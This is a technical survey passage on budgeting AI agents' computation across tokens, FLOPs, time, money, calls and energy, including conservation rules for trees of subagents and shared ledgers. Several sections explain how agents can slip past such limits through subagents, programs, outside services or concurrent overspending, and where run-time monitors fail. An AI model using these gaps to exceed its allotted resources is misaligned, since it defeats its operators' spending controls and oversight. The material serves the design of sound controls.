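In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network, some models start by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affects which models succeed as well as how many tasks they complete.

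Six points is not a large effect for a benchmark of this kind. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they used. Anthropic's significance test makes chance an unlikely explanation for its result, but a six-point difference between two published scores would be much weaker evidence of a real effect. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points. Anthropic used the same tasks in every setting, so the defects alone can't explain the difference, though its size might change on the corrected version.

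The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. With five times the baseline memory, success rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

None of these figures measures the full contribution of outside computation. Even Anthropic's strictest setting gave the agent a computer powerful enough for the typical task, so the experiment compares an adequate machine with a more powerful one. Removing the machine can have a much larger effect. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, models solved nearly three times as many problems with a Python interpreter as without one.

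Benchmark designers now try to keep resource limits from affecting scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to choose limits loose enough not to change the results, and gave every task eight hours. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the scores describe agents with ample outside resources and may not show what the same agents can do in a more restricted sandbox.

### Machine-learning competitions

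Hardware should matter most when the task is to train a model. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on such work using 75 past Kaggle competitions. The best agent at the time, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, reached at least the level of a bronze medal in 16.9 percent of the competitions. The paper also examines how performance changed when agents got more resources of various kinds.

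More recent papers have mostly used a single machine configuration throughout, but the configuration differs from paper to paper. *MLExpert* uses an H200 graphics processor, 20 virtual processor cores and 220 gigabytes of memory for up to 12 hours per task. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gives its agents an older A100, 12 cores and 144 gigabytes. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) allows 24 hours with two RTX 4090s and 36 virtual cores.

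Fixing the hardware is the right choice for comparing two designs within one paper, but it can't show what the hardware contributes. Comparisons across papers mix the effects of design and hardware. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* compares its agent with scores that other groups reported to MLE-bench. It describes its machine as almost the same as the one the benchmark requires, which reduces the problem, but part of any difference in scores could still come from the hardware.

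### A share of time is not a share of capability

We can't infer from these measurements that an agent that spends 30 percent of its time or energy outside the model gets 30 percent of its ability from that work. For example, a two-second test in a ten-minute session can reveal that a repair is wrong and save the whole attempt.

Much tool use also achieves nothing. In Yuan and colleagues' study, Gemma without its reasoning mode made 2,757 attempts to edit files on one benchmark, and 95.4 percent of them failed. One run lasted 786 rounds. Zheng and colleagues saw an agent run the same test command up to 56 times in a row. All of this counts as activity outside the model, and it may take up most of the time in some runs.

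Measuring how much outside computation helps an agent would require fixing its token budget, varying the processor time its tools can use, and recording its success rate at each level. Anthropic came closest to this in its experiment, but it changed processor and memory limits together and did not report how many tokens or how much processor time the agents used. Its examples suggest that memory was often the obstacle. No one has yet measured how much more an agent could do with a hundred times the processor time and the same token budget.

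## How each budget unit records delegated work

A budget can count tokens, FLOPs, time, money, calls or energy, and the same job can be large in one unit and tiny in another. Suppose an agent has to plan a week of deliveries for a company with several dozen vans, and could reach an acceptable plan in any of four ways.

### One task, four routes

- Reasoning alone: the model works out the plan in 1,000,000 tokens of its own text.
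- A program: the model writes 2,000 tokens, mostly code, and the program searches for a plan for ten minutes on one processor core.
- Subagents: the parent uses 30,000 tokens and starts 20 subagents, each of which plans one district with 50,000 tokens.
- An outside query: the model uses 3,000 tokens to describe the problem to a free optimisation service and read the reply.

Putting figures on these takes some assumptions. Every model here performs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, writes 50 tokens a second and costs $20 per million tokens, which is what Anthropic charges for output from Claude Opus 5.5. The core performs 10¹⁰ operations a second and costs five cents an hour. The parent waits while its subagents all run at once, and the outside service replies after a minute. (Treating every token as output overstates the cost of text that a model only reads.)

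A meter on the first model alone records this:

| Route | Tokens | FLOPs | Model's time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 h 33 min | $20.00 |
| Program | 2,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 40 s | $0.04 |
| Subagents | 30,000 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 10 min | $0.60 |
| Outside query | 3,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1 min | $0.06 |

A meter on everything the customer could observe records this:

| Route | Tokens | FLOPs | Elapsed time | Cost | Calls |
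|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 h 33 min | $20.00 | 0 |
| Program | 2,000 | 4.06 × 10¹⁴ | 10 min 40 s | $0.05 | 1 |
| Subagents | 1,030,000 | 2.06 × 10¹⁷ | 26 min 40 s | $20.60 | 20 |
| Outside query | 3,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ + unknown | 2 min | $0.06 | 1 |

Reasoning alone and using subagents take nearly the same amount of computation. In the first table the subagent route looks 33 times smaller, and in the second it is 3 percent larger. (The million tokens of reasoning would really take more arithmetic than this, because the rule of two FLOPs per parameter leaves out the work of referring back to earlier text, which grows with the length of the context.)

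For the program and the outside query, the wider meter changes little except the time. Only the service's operator knows how much computation the query took. A thousand cores running for the full minute would perform 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, only doubling the FLOPs on that row. A hundred graphics processors, at the 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second assumed earlier, would perform 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, thirty times as many as the million tokens of reasoning took.

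### Tokens

Work that a language model didn't do has no natural token count. One could still convert a program's ten-minute run into tokens, but the figure would depend on which quantity the conversion holds equal.

| Basis of conversion | Ten minutes on one core, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Same arithmetic | 30 |
| Same price | about 420 |
| Same time | 30,000 |
| Writing out every operation, one token each | 6 × 10¹² |

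Each basis is defensible for some purpose. Running code would use almost none of a budget on the first basis and would exceed any budget on the last.

Tokens also differ in price. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $20 per million tokens of output, $4 per million of fresh input and $0.20 per million of input whose processing it has stored from an earlier request. In an example from its price list, an hour-long coding session uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens. The token count is 65,000 whether or not any input is stored, but the session costs $0.58 if all the input is fresh and about $0.43 if 40,000 of the input tokens come from storage.

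If a token budget covers every agent in the tree, an agent can't get around it by delegating to subagents, though someone then has to divide the budget among the agents. Agents can still get uncounted computation by running programs or making outside queries. The million tokens used for one long piece of reasoning would also be enough for 500 programs like the one in the example, which would use 83 hours of processor time in total.

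### FLOPs

FLOPs add up across machines, and the program's share of the sum in the example comes to about 1.5 percent.

That share is a poor measure of how useful the program was. The agent could instead use the million-token route's 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to run a thousand cores for the five and a half hours that the reasoning takes.

The choice of algorithm matters as well. Sorting a million addresses by comparing every pair takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, while a standard sorting method takes about 2 × 10⁷. Both programs produce the same list, but a limit can stop the first without affecting the second.

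A strict FLOP meter leaves out the integer operations mentioned earlier and memory lookups, which take up much of a route planner's time. The tables above include this work by counting every operation of the core as a FLOP, which errs toward overcounting the program's computation. This method also leaves open whether a multiplication should count the same at every precision, since language models often run on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and scientific programs on 64-bit ones.

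Customers often can't count FLOPs because companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish the models' parameter counts. The figure of 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token would therefore be a guess. Even a perfect count on the customer's side wouldn't settle how to count the outside query or any program that runs on ordinary processors.

### Time on the clock

A wall-clock budget counts the time the agent spends waiting for delegated work, whatever system does that work. It needs no cooperation from the outside service and no way to convert between code execution and generated text. But it records a minute of work on a thousand machines the same as a minute on one.

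The theory of parallel computing has two measures for this. The *work* of a job, written T₁, is the time it would take on a single processor. Its *span*, written T∞, is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, and therefore the time the job would take with unlimited processors. With p processors, the elapsed time Tₚ satisfies

max(T₁/p, T∞) ≤ Tₚ ≤ T∞ + (T₁ − T∞)/p.

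The lower bound holds because p processors can do at most p steps at once and adding processors cannot shorten the chain. The upper bound, from a theorem Richard Brent published in 1974, holds as long as no processor is idle while a step is ready to run.

In the subagent route, each stream of generated text corresponds to a processor. The work is 1,030,000 tokens. Because the subagents run in parallel, the span is only 80,000 tokens, the parent's 30,000 plus one subagent's 50,000.

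| Streams at once (p) | Lower bound | Time taken | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 h 43 min | 5 h 43 min | 5 h 43 min |
| 5 | 1 h 9 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 30 min |
| 20 | 27 min | 27 min | 43 min |
| 100 | 27 min | 27 min | 30 min |

For budgets, the useful part is the lower bound turned around. If a task must finish within time T, then

T₁ ≤ pT,

so a time limit restricts the total computation only if something also restricts p. Suppose a script in the parent's sandbox started 1,000 subagents instead of 20. The task would still take 27 minutes, but it would use about 50 million tokens and cost about $1,000.

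Anthropic's code container does restrict p, because it has a single processor. When Claude calls tools from a script there, each block of Python may run for at most 90 seconds, or 9 × 10¹¹ operations at the assumed rate. The time limit therefore caps the work in each block, but an agent can run many blocks.

Setting a time limit also means deciding when the clock runs. Anthropic counts session time for the agents it hosts only while the session is running, not while it waits for a person's next message or approval. If the clock stops when an agent gives its answer, it would not count the time used by a program the agent leaves running in the background.

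Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, compared the units on real software projects. They ran three coding agents on 354 tasks, once with parallel subagents and once without, under the same time budget. The differences were largest on LoopsBench, a benchmark of long, multi-stage software development, from which they took 28 tasks:

| Agent | Subagents | Time (min) | Tokens (millions) | Shell calls | Tasks solved |
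|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | no | 17.7 | 11.5 | 145 | 6 |
| Codex | yes | 18.8 | 51.7 | 506 | 7 |
| Claude Code | no | 74.8 | 15.5 | 107 | 2 |
| Claude Code | yes | 91.5 | 21.7 | 792 | 6 |
| Kimi Code | no | 52.7 | 11.3 | 121 | 7 |
| Kimi Code | yes | 55.8 | 41.5 | 618 | 7 |

With subagents, Codex averaged 6 percent more wall-clock time per task and four and a half times as many tokens.

The extra computation didn't reliably improve success rates or save time. Claude Code solved four more LoopsBench tasks with subagents, but its success rate on the short bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified fell from 83 to 59 percent. Average run time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Of the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without subagents, only 46 were at least a fifth faster with them.

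One of their cases shows how the span can cancel the gain from delegating. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for handling genetic sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it gave 22 of the program's commands to 20 subagents, which all started within 11 seconds. It then waited for the whole batch, assuming each subagent could take up to two hours. When the 40 minutes ran out, two had reported back and the other 18 were still running. The main agent never assembled or tested anything, and the result passed 92 of 440 tests.

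Some benchmarks now report the span. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents delegate, counts *critical steps*, which are the main agent's own steps plus, for each group of parallel subagents, the steps of the slowest one. Twenty parallel subagents that take ten steps each add ten to the count, the same as a single subagent would. *SwarmBench* (2026) comes closer to comparing work with elapsed time by dividing the total duration of all model and tool calls by the time on the clock. For the delivery task with subagents, this ratio would be about 13. Pointless subagents also raise the ratio, so *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains models to lead teams of research agents, considers the speedup alongside total tokens, the longest branch and the quality of the answers.

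A time limit therefore stops the million tokens of reasoning more effectively than it stops any other route. The model can still use subagents, as well as any program or outside service that can spread its work over more machines.

### Money

A dollar budget covers anything someone charges for, including things no other unit can easily combine, such as searches at a cent each, sandbox time at five cents an hour and tokens from several models. Dollars are also the unit most customers care about.

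Prices follow computation only loosely, though. Anthropic charges $20 for a million tokens of Opus 5.5 output at the standard rate, $10 for batch processing, $22 if processing must stay in the United States and $40 in a faster mode. The model does about the same arithmetic each time. If the parent in the delivery example ran its 20 subagents on Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.50 per million output tokens, the whole route would cost $1.10 instead of $20.60. Some of that reduction comes from the smaller model doing less computation, but outsiders can't tell how much.

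Prices also change. A dollar buys about 13,000 output tokens from Claude Opus 4, an older model still on the price list, and 50,000 from Opus 5.5. An operator who moves to the newer model with the same dollar limit nearly quadruples the token allowance, and each token probably comes from a more capable model. Liu and Li argue that a cost in money is meaningful only together with the model version, the pricing date and the billing rules.

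A dollar total omits anything free. The free container-hours mentioned earlier are enough to keep two of Anthropic's containers running day and night. The outside query in the example costs only the six cents of tokens around it. A machine the operator already owns has no hourly price unless the operator assigns one, such as the rent for a similar machine. A dollar budget therefore limits work sent through the two expensive routes, but not work done with free services, free allowances or the operator's own hardware.

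### Calls and energy

Calls are easy to count because the surrounding software handles each one. But reasoning alone makes no calls, so an agent could generate a million tokens of it without using any of a call budget. A call limit also counts a program that runs for ten minutes the same as one that finishes in a second. How much the limit restricts an agent depends on what counts as a call. The search tool in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* accepts a list of queries in a single request, and each query uses one unit of the budget. If each request used one unit instead, an agent could submit fifty queries for one unit.

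Energy can be summed across machines, as FLOPs can, and it includes the integer and memory operations that FLOPs omit. It also includes the power that processors draw while waiting. At 50 tokens a second and the power that Luo and colleagues measured, 800 watts during inference and 150 during tool calls, the graphics processors would use 32 kilojoules to write the 2,000 tokens of the program route and 90 kilojoules while they waited for the program to finish. An operator who served other customers during the wait could reasonably attribute none of the 90 kilojoules to the task. The customer's meter doesn't record energy used by an outside service, so work delegated to one would still escape the budget.

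### One combined cost

Since every unit misses something, an obvious remedy is to convert several into one. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* does this with money. The cost of answering a question x with a strategy π is

C(x; π) = c_token(x; π) + Σᵢ cᵢ(x; π) · Pᵢ

where c_token is the price of the tokens, cᵢ is the number of calls to tool i, and Pᵢ is the price of one such call. The researchers set Pᵢ at a tenth of a cent for searching and for reading a web page alike, an average over their experiments.

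They used the formula to evaluate BATS, a search agent that adapts to its remaining budget. BATS keeps a checklist of things to try and verifies each proposed answer against the question. It then decides whether to continue its current search or start again, based on how many calls remain. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly, about twice the 12.6 percent of the ordinary agent described earlier.

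Those two agents had the same budget, but the ordinary agent spent about ten cents per question, while BATS made 87 searches and spent $1.10. Measuring the combined cost reveals this difference and allows a fairer comparison with an ordinary agent that runs repeatedly and takes a majority vote. BATS also did better in that comparison. On a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, a version of BATS that stops at the first answer to pass its check got more than 37 percent right for about 23 cents a question, while the repeated runs cost over 50 cents a question for a similar score.

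The tools' share of the combined cost depends on their prices. BATS spent $1.10 per question, of which about 101 tool calls account for ten cents. At Anthropic's current rates of one cent per search and nothing for fetching a page, the same calls would cost 87 cents and make up nearly half the total. An agent trained to minimise the combined cost would search much less at Anthropic's rates, even though the search engine does the same work per search.

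Because the price per call is fixed, the delivery program would add a tenth of a cent no matter how long it ran. In the paper's coding experiment, agents ran about 50 shell commands per task, but the reported cost covers only tokens, not the commands. Charging by the processor-second would fix this for the sandbox, but not for an outside service that doesn't disclose its processor-seconds.

### Separate limits

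The combined cost in that paper is something the researchers calculated afterwards. The budgets they actually enforced on the search agents were separate, one for searches and one for pages read, and a run ended when either ran out. In general, a single total over K resources requires

P₁x₁ + P₂x₂ + … + P_K x_K ≤ B

where xᵢ is the amount used of resource i, while a vector of limits requires

x₁ ≤ b₁, x₂ ≤ b₂, …, x_K ≤ b_K.

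A single total lets an agent trade one resource for another at the listed prices, and a vector forbids this. Take limits of 100,000 output tokens, 50 searches and one container-hour. At current prices, using all three in full would cost $2.00, $0.50 and $0.05, or $2.55 altogether. Now replace them with a single limit of $2.55:

| Resource | Separate limits | Most that a $2.55 total allows |
|---|---|---|
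| Output tokens | 100,000 | 127,500 |
| Searches | 50 | 255 |
| Container-hours | 1 | 51 |

(The right-hand column ignores the free container-hours and the tokens an agent uses to make a search or write a program.) The change hardly affects tokens, but it multiplies the possible running time of code by 51. The factor is the total divided by the resource's share of it, so the cheapest resource always gains the most. Processor time costs far less than inference, so a single dollar total is least effective at limiting long-running programs.

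When the purpose is to control spending, letting an agent trade one resource for another is a benefit, because an agent that can choose the cheapest way to do a job will usually get more done for the money. A vector of separate limits can stop the agent with most of its allowance unspent. Something similar happened to the ordinary search agent when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with limits of 30 searches and 30 page visits per question. It used up its searches on 43 percent of the questions but opened only about one page on average. The limits seem to have had little effect on accuracy, which was 9.0 percent with them and 10.0 percent with 100 of each. For a test on customer-service conversations, the same researchers switched to one limit on all tool calls together, so that the agent could divide them freely.

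The paper leaves joint limits on tokens, delay and tool calls to future work. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, take on two of the three. Their agent has a budget of tool calls and a budget of output tokens, and after each step the software subtracts what the step used from each. The agent explores several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree, and a model scores how promising each branch is. The fraction of the budget that remains is

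r = min(calls left / calls allowed, tokens left / tokens allowed),

so whichever resource is scarcer governs. The agent then picks its next branch with a probability proportional to the branch's score raised to the power 1/r.

Suppose the limits are 20 calls and 10,000 tokens, and two branches have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. At the start r is 1, and the agent picks the better branch two times in three. After 15 calls and 2,000 tokens, a quarter of the calls and four-fifths of the tokens remain, so r is 0.25. The method now raises the scores to the fourth power, and the agent picks the better branch 16 times in 17. It can't use the remaining tokens in place of calls, so it behaves like an agent that is nearly out of budget. The researchers report that on questions requiring several facts, this method with a small budget beat parallel attempts with four times the budget.

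In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, each successful tool call uses one unit whatever it computes, and a failed call uses none. That is reasonable for the searches in the paper's experiments. In the delivery task, however, it would not limit the computation done by the ten-minute program, because a budget vector restricts only the resources it lists. Adding a limit on total processor time across every machine the agent can use would cover that program, and counting tokens across all agents would cover subagents. The computation behind the outside query would remain unlimited unless the service itself capped it per request.

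## Sharing one budget across a tree of agents

Every agent in the 85-agent tree described earlier can stay within a limit of 50,000 tokens while the tree as a whole uses 4.25 million. Limits on single requests have the same weakness, because the agent decides how many requests to make. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports that long tool-calling chains raised the cost of a single query by up to 658 times. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system ran up a $47,000 bill by asking each other for clarification for eleven days.

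### The conservation rule

To limit the total, an agent has to pay for its subagents out of its own budget. The rule is that an agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its children may not exceed its own budget. For an agent A with budget b_A, own spending c_A and children with budgets b₁ to b_k,

c_A + b₁ + … + b_k ≤ b_A.

If every agent in a finite tree follows this rule, the whole tree stays within the root's budget. The proof is by induction from the bottom of the tree. Let T_A be the total that agent A and its descendants spend.

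- If A has no children, T_A is just c_A, and the rule gives c_A ≤ b_A.
- If A has children, suppose each child's part of the tree stays within that child's budget, so T₁ ≤ b₁ and so on. Then T_A = c_A + T₁ + … + T_k ≤ c_A + b₁ + … + b_k ≤ b_A.

The agents at the bottom therefore stay within their budgets, so their parents do too, and so on up to the root. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the tree or what the agents do.

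Suppose the root of the 85-agent tree has a budget of one million tokens, and every agent with children divides its budget into five equal parts, one for itself and one for each child.

| Level | Agents | Own spending allowed, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| First level below | 4 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Second level below | 16 | 8,000 | 128,000 |
| Third level below | 64 | 8,000 | 512,000 |
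| Total | 85 | | 1,000,000 |

The parent's own spending is easy to leave out of the rule. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) first try the proof without it in the appendix to *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*. Requiring only that the children's budgets fit within b_A gives T_A ≤ c_A + b_A, which could be twice the budget. In the tree above, each of the four levels could then spend a full million.

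In their example, an orchestrator may use 30 loop iterations and 100 tool calls. Its three subagents receive 15, 5 and 10 iterations and 50, 15 and 35 calls. These allocations use up both limits, so the orchestrator has nothing left for its own steps. The example obeys the full rule only if the orchestrator is ordinary software that uses no iterations or calls.

Splitting a budget in advance can also waste it, since one subagent may run out while another has plenty left. Ye and Tan suggest dividing the budget by the estimated difficulty of each part, holding back 10 to 15 percent as a reserve, and returning whatever a finished agent didn't use to a shared pool. A system can also let every agent draw on one pool from the start. The rule still applies if each call in progress is treated as a child of the root whose budget is the most that call could use.

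### Ten agents and one balance

Agents working at the same time can overdraw a shared pool even if each one checks the balance first. Suppose ten subagents each see that 100,000 tokens are left, and each then uses 100,000. Together they use a million, which is 900,000 more than the pool held. This happens because checking the balance and using tokens are separate steps, so all ten can check before any of them has used anything.

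Microsoft ran into a related bug while testing TokenOps, its software for controlling the cost of agent runs. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes under a $2 cap for the whole run. Each process counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this with a single ledger that both agents read and write. A shared ledger isn't enough for ten agents working at once, though, because all ten can read the same correct balance and together overspend it.

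The repair is to take tokens out of the pool before spending them:

1. Before a call, the agent's software asks to reserve the most that the call could use. The ledger checks that this much is available and subtracts it in one indivisible operation, so no other request can come between the check and the subtraction.
2. The call runs, under a limit that keeps it within the reservation.
3. When the call ends, the ledger records what it actually used. This is settlement.
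4. The unused part of the reservation goes back to the pool.

With the same pool of 100,000 tokens, suppose each of the ten agents wants to reserve 30,000.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 reserve 30,000 each | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Agent 4 asks for 30,000 and has to wait | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Agent 1 finishes, having used 12,000 | 28,000 | 60,000 | 12,000 |
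| Agent 2 finishes, having used 20,000 | 38,000 | 30,000 | 32,000 |
| Agent 4 reserves 30,000 | 8,000 | 60,000 | 32,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000, so spending can never exceed it.

The method requires a maximum for every call. For a model call, that is the length of the prompt plus the cap on output. For a program in a sandbox, it could be a time limit. Some outside services have no maximum, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Reserving for the worst case also leaves tokens unused. If most calls in the example used only 5,000 tokens, the pool could have supported twenty at once, but reservations of 30,000 allow only three.

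### Lost replies and late charges

When an agent doesn't reply, returning its reserved tokens to the pool after a timeout can lead to overspending, because the agent's request may still go through. Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. A user authorises two payments, and a coordinator gives one each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator eventually assumes that A has failed and takes its unit back, and B uses that unit for another payment. Then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments on an authorisation for two, even though the allocations added up at every point.

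However long the coordinator waits, it can't tell a request that never arrived from one that succeeded but whose reply is still on its way. The same uncertainty could arise over token use if a provider finishes and bills for a reply after the connection has dropped.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep an amount charged while its status is uncertain. Their ledger has six categories (available, in transit between agents, reserved, uncertain, spent and forfeited), which always add up to the amount issued. Before a request goes out, the agent's software saves the reservation to permanent storage and marks it as uncertain. If a signed receipt then shows the actual charge, any remainder becomes available again. Otherwise, the amount stays uncertain until the receiving side proves that the request never took effect and that it will reject the request if it arrives later, or until the system writes the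 amount off for good.

This covers most of the ways in which a distributed system can fail:

- After a crash, the software finds the saved reservation and asks the receiving side what happened to the request.
- A retry carries the same identifier as the original request, so the receiving side returns the earlier result instead of charging twice.
- A late charge still has its reservation waiting. If the system has already written the amount off, the charge fits within the write-off, which was for the maximum.
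- If the network splits, the agents on each side can spend only what they already held. Letting both sides use the same last unit would risk spending it twice.

The drawback is that some of the budget may become unusable. An agent that has lost contact with the others and used up its share may have to stop for good, and any budget written off for a request is never recovered, even if the request used none of it. The guarantee also depends on the service being called. If the service issues receipts but can't recognise a repeated request, the system may have to write off more. If the only record is the agent's own report, the ledger will balance but may not match actual use.

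Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with programs that explore possible orders of events in a small system, and by deliberately crashing two real processes. Spending stayed within the budget in every case. They also broke a version on purpose by adding a refund after a timeout, and the tests detected the fault. They didn't test the protocol with hosted language models or in production.

### Checking during the run

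Ye and Tan's agents each work under a *contract*, which limits resources such as tokens, calls, searches and time, and sets conditions for success. A monitor outside the model adds up what the agent has used after every action and stops it when it reaches a limit. Ye and Tan acknowledge that this can't stop a single call that uses too many tokens, because its token count is known only once it returns.

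Ye and Tan ran four experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the one that tests conservation, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, with a total budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law in 50 trials. But the law as enforced requires only that the three agents' budgets add up to no more than the total. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. That overshoot is bigger than the 10 to 15 percent reserve that Ye and Tan recommend, so the agents could have exceeded the total if the other two had used their full budgets. The quality of the reports also varied much less when the agents had contracts, but mainly because one run without contracts was disastrous. Without that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower.

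In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, compared with no token limit and up to six rounds without one. Average use fell by 90 percent with the contract, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the number of problems solved fell from 42 to 37. The loss isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test on 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size. The token limit probably did little, since contracted runs seldom came near 50,000. Most of the saving must have come from the limit on rounds or from messages showing the agents how much of their budget was left, and the experiment can't separate the two.

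In the third experiment, agents wrote public messages for 24 emergencies. Agents whose contract set a quality threshold and a limit on revisions used 23 percent fewer tokens than those without a contract, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything.

The last experiment gave 50 logic puzzles to a model in three modes:

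| Mode | Reasoning effort | Time limit | Correct | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | none | 30 s | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | low | 60 s | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | medium | 90 s | 86% | 10% |

Ye and Tan interpret this as a trade-off between resources and quality. But the urgent and balanced modes differ by 16 percentage points in both correct answers and timeouts. If the paper counted timeouts as wrong answers, the urgent mode correctly solved about 95 percent of the puzzles it finished, and the balanced mode about 96 percent. So the extra minute may have improved the results much more than the extra reasoning did.

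### Checking the plan first

Talluri and colleagues check a plan's budgets before any model call, whereas a monitor can detect overcommitment only after the agents have started using resources. Their software lists the agents to start and the budget of each in six resources, including tokens, tool calls and seconds. It goes through the plan once and rejects it if any agent's commitments exceed its budget in any resource. The check takes time proportional to the number of agents and connections in the plan.

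Such a check takes almost no computation and catches some mistakes, but it can't replace limits during the run. The conservation rule includes the parent's own use of the budget, which nobody knows in advance, so the plan has to include an allowance for it and something has to enforce it. An agent that decides to start another subagent halfway through also needs a new check at that point.

The proof by Talluri and colleagues depends on a tracker that keeps each agent within its budget. Their procedure, as printed, checks before each round whether the agent has already reached a limit, and makes the call if it has not. An agent with one token left can therefore start a call that uses thousands. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget.

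For token use that varies, they derive an upper limit on the probability of a large overrun and describe it as vanishingly small, but its size depends on the budget. They assume each step uses at most 6,000 tokens. For their coding agent, which has a budget of 10,000 tokens over five steps, the formula shows only that the chance of using 20,000 or more is at most 33 percent. Reserving 6,000 tokens before each step, and refusing the step if fewer remain, would guarantee that the agent stays within 10,000.

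Talluri and colleagues measured how well their system picks a team structure and how fast it runs, using a simplified test setup instead of real coding environments. They haven't yet shown that a tree of live agents stays within its budget.

### Run-wide limits in current software

Docker's *Budget* documents both a limit for a whole run and named budgets that several agents can share. If two agents list the same $0.03 budget, they can spend $0.03 between them. The time limit works the same way. It counts the agents' combined working time rather than elapsed time, so ten subagents that each work for a minute should use ten minutes of it.

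Docker checks the limits only between turns, so a run can exceed them by whatever the turn in progress uses. If several agents are working at once, each can presumably finish its turn, so the overshoot grows with the number of agents. Replies from a model with no listed price, such as one running on the user's own machine, add nothing to the dollar total, although the software displays a warning. By default, no budget is declared and a run has no limit.

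TokenOps is meant for runs across several services. Microsoft points out that the usual cost-control tools count spending per access key, while one run may use several keys and providers. TokenOps gives the run an identifier and passes it along with every call, including calls from an agent on another server. Before each call, it compares the call's worst-case cost with the remaining budget, and it can switch to a cheaper model, shorten the output or refuse the call.

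By default, though, each process checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger just after each call. This avoids a network delay but allows simultaneous calls to overspend, as in the ten-subagent example. A stricter mode reads the shared ledger before every call. To be safe, it also has to subtract what calls already in progress may use from the remaining budget.

In 27 test runs, TokenOps cut average spending from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft says the software can't determine whether an answer is correct, so these figures don't show whether the cheaper runs did the job equally well.

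The Claude Agent SDK has three separate limits, which Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* lists with their defaults:

| Limit | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 levels below the main agent | Agents at the lowest level can't start others |
| Concurrency | 20 subagents at once | The software refuses to start another until one finishes |
| Spending | none | The software starts no more subagents, stops those in the background and ends the query |

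The 85-agent tree has three levels below the root, so the depth limit permits it. But the first two levels contain 20 subagents, and if they all stayed active, the concurrency limit would prevent any of the 64 at the bottom from starting. Neither limit bounds the total number of subagents, because an agent can start 20, wait for them to finish and start 20 more. The concurrency limit also doesn't apply to sessions that use a setting called ultracode.

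Only the spending limit covers the whole tree, and a developer has to switch it on. According to Anthropic, it counts only the current call to the software, so it excludes spending carried over from a resumed session. Clearing the conversation also resets the budget. Agents that Anthropic hosts have the wider session budget described earlier, which Avilla says covers the tokens of every thread in the session.

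### Telling a model its budget

Agents in the tree may not keep to the budgets they are given, because models respond to such numbers unreliably. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that putting a suitable token budget in the prompt cut output by 68 percent and accuracy by less than 5 percent. Tight budgets worked less well. In one example, a model used 258 tokens with no budget, 86 when asked to use fewer than 50, and 157 when asked to use fewer than 10. Han and colleagues call this effect *token elasticity*.

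The model went over the limit both times, and the stricter instruction produced the longer answer. In the earlier experiment, models didn't reliably make fewer tool calls as the price rose. Together, these results suggest that a stated budget helps reduce average spending but is of little use as a hard limit. Training can help, as in Ye and Tan's BudgetThinker, which inserts reminders while the model is writing and trains it to finish within the limit.

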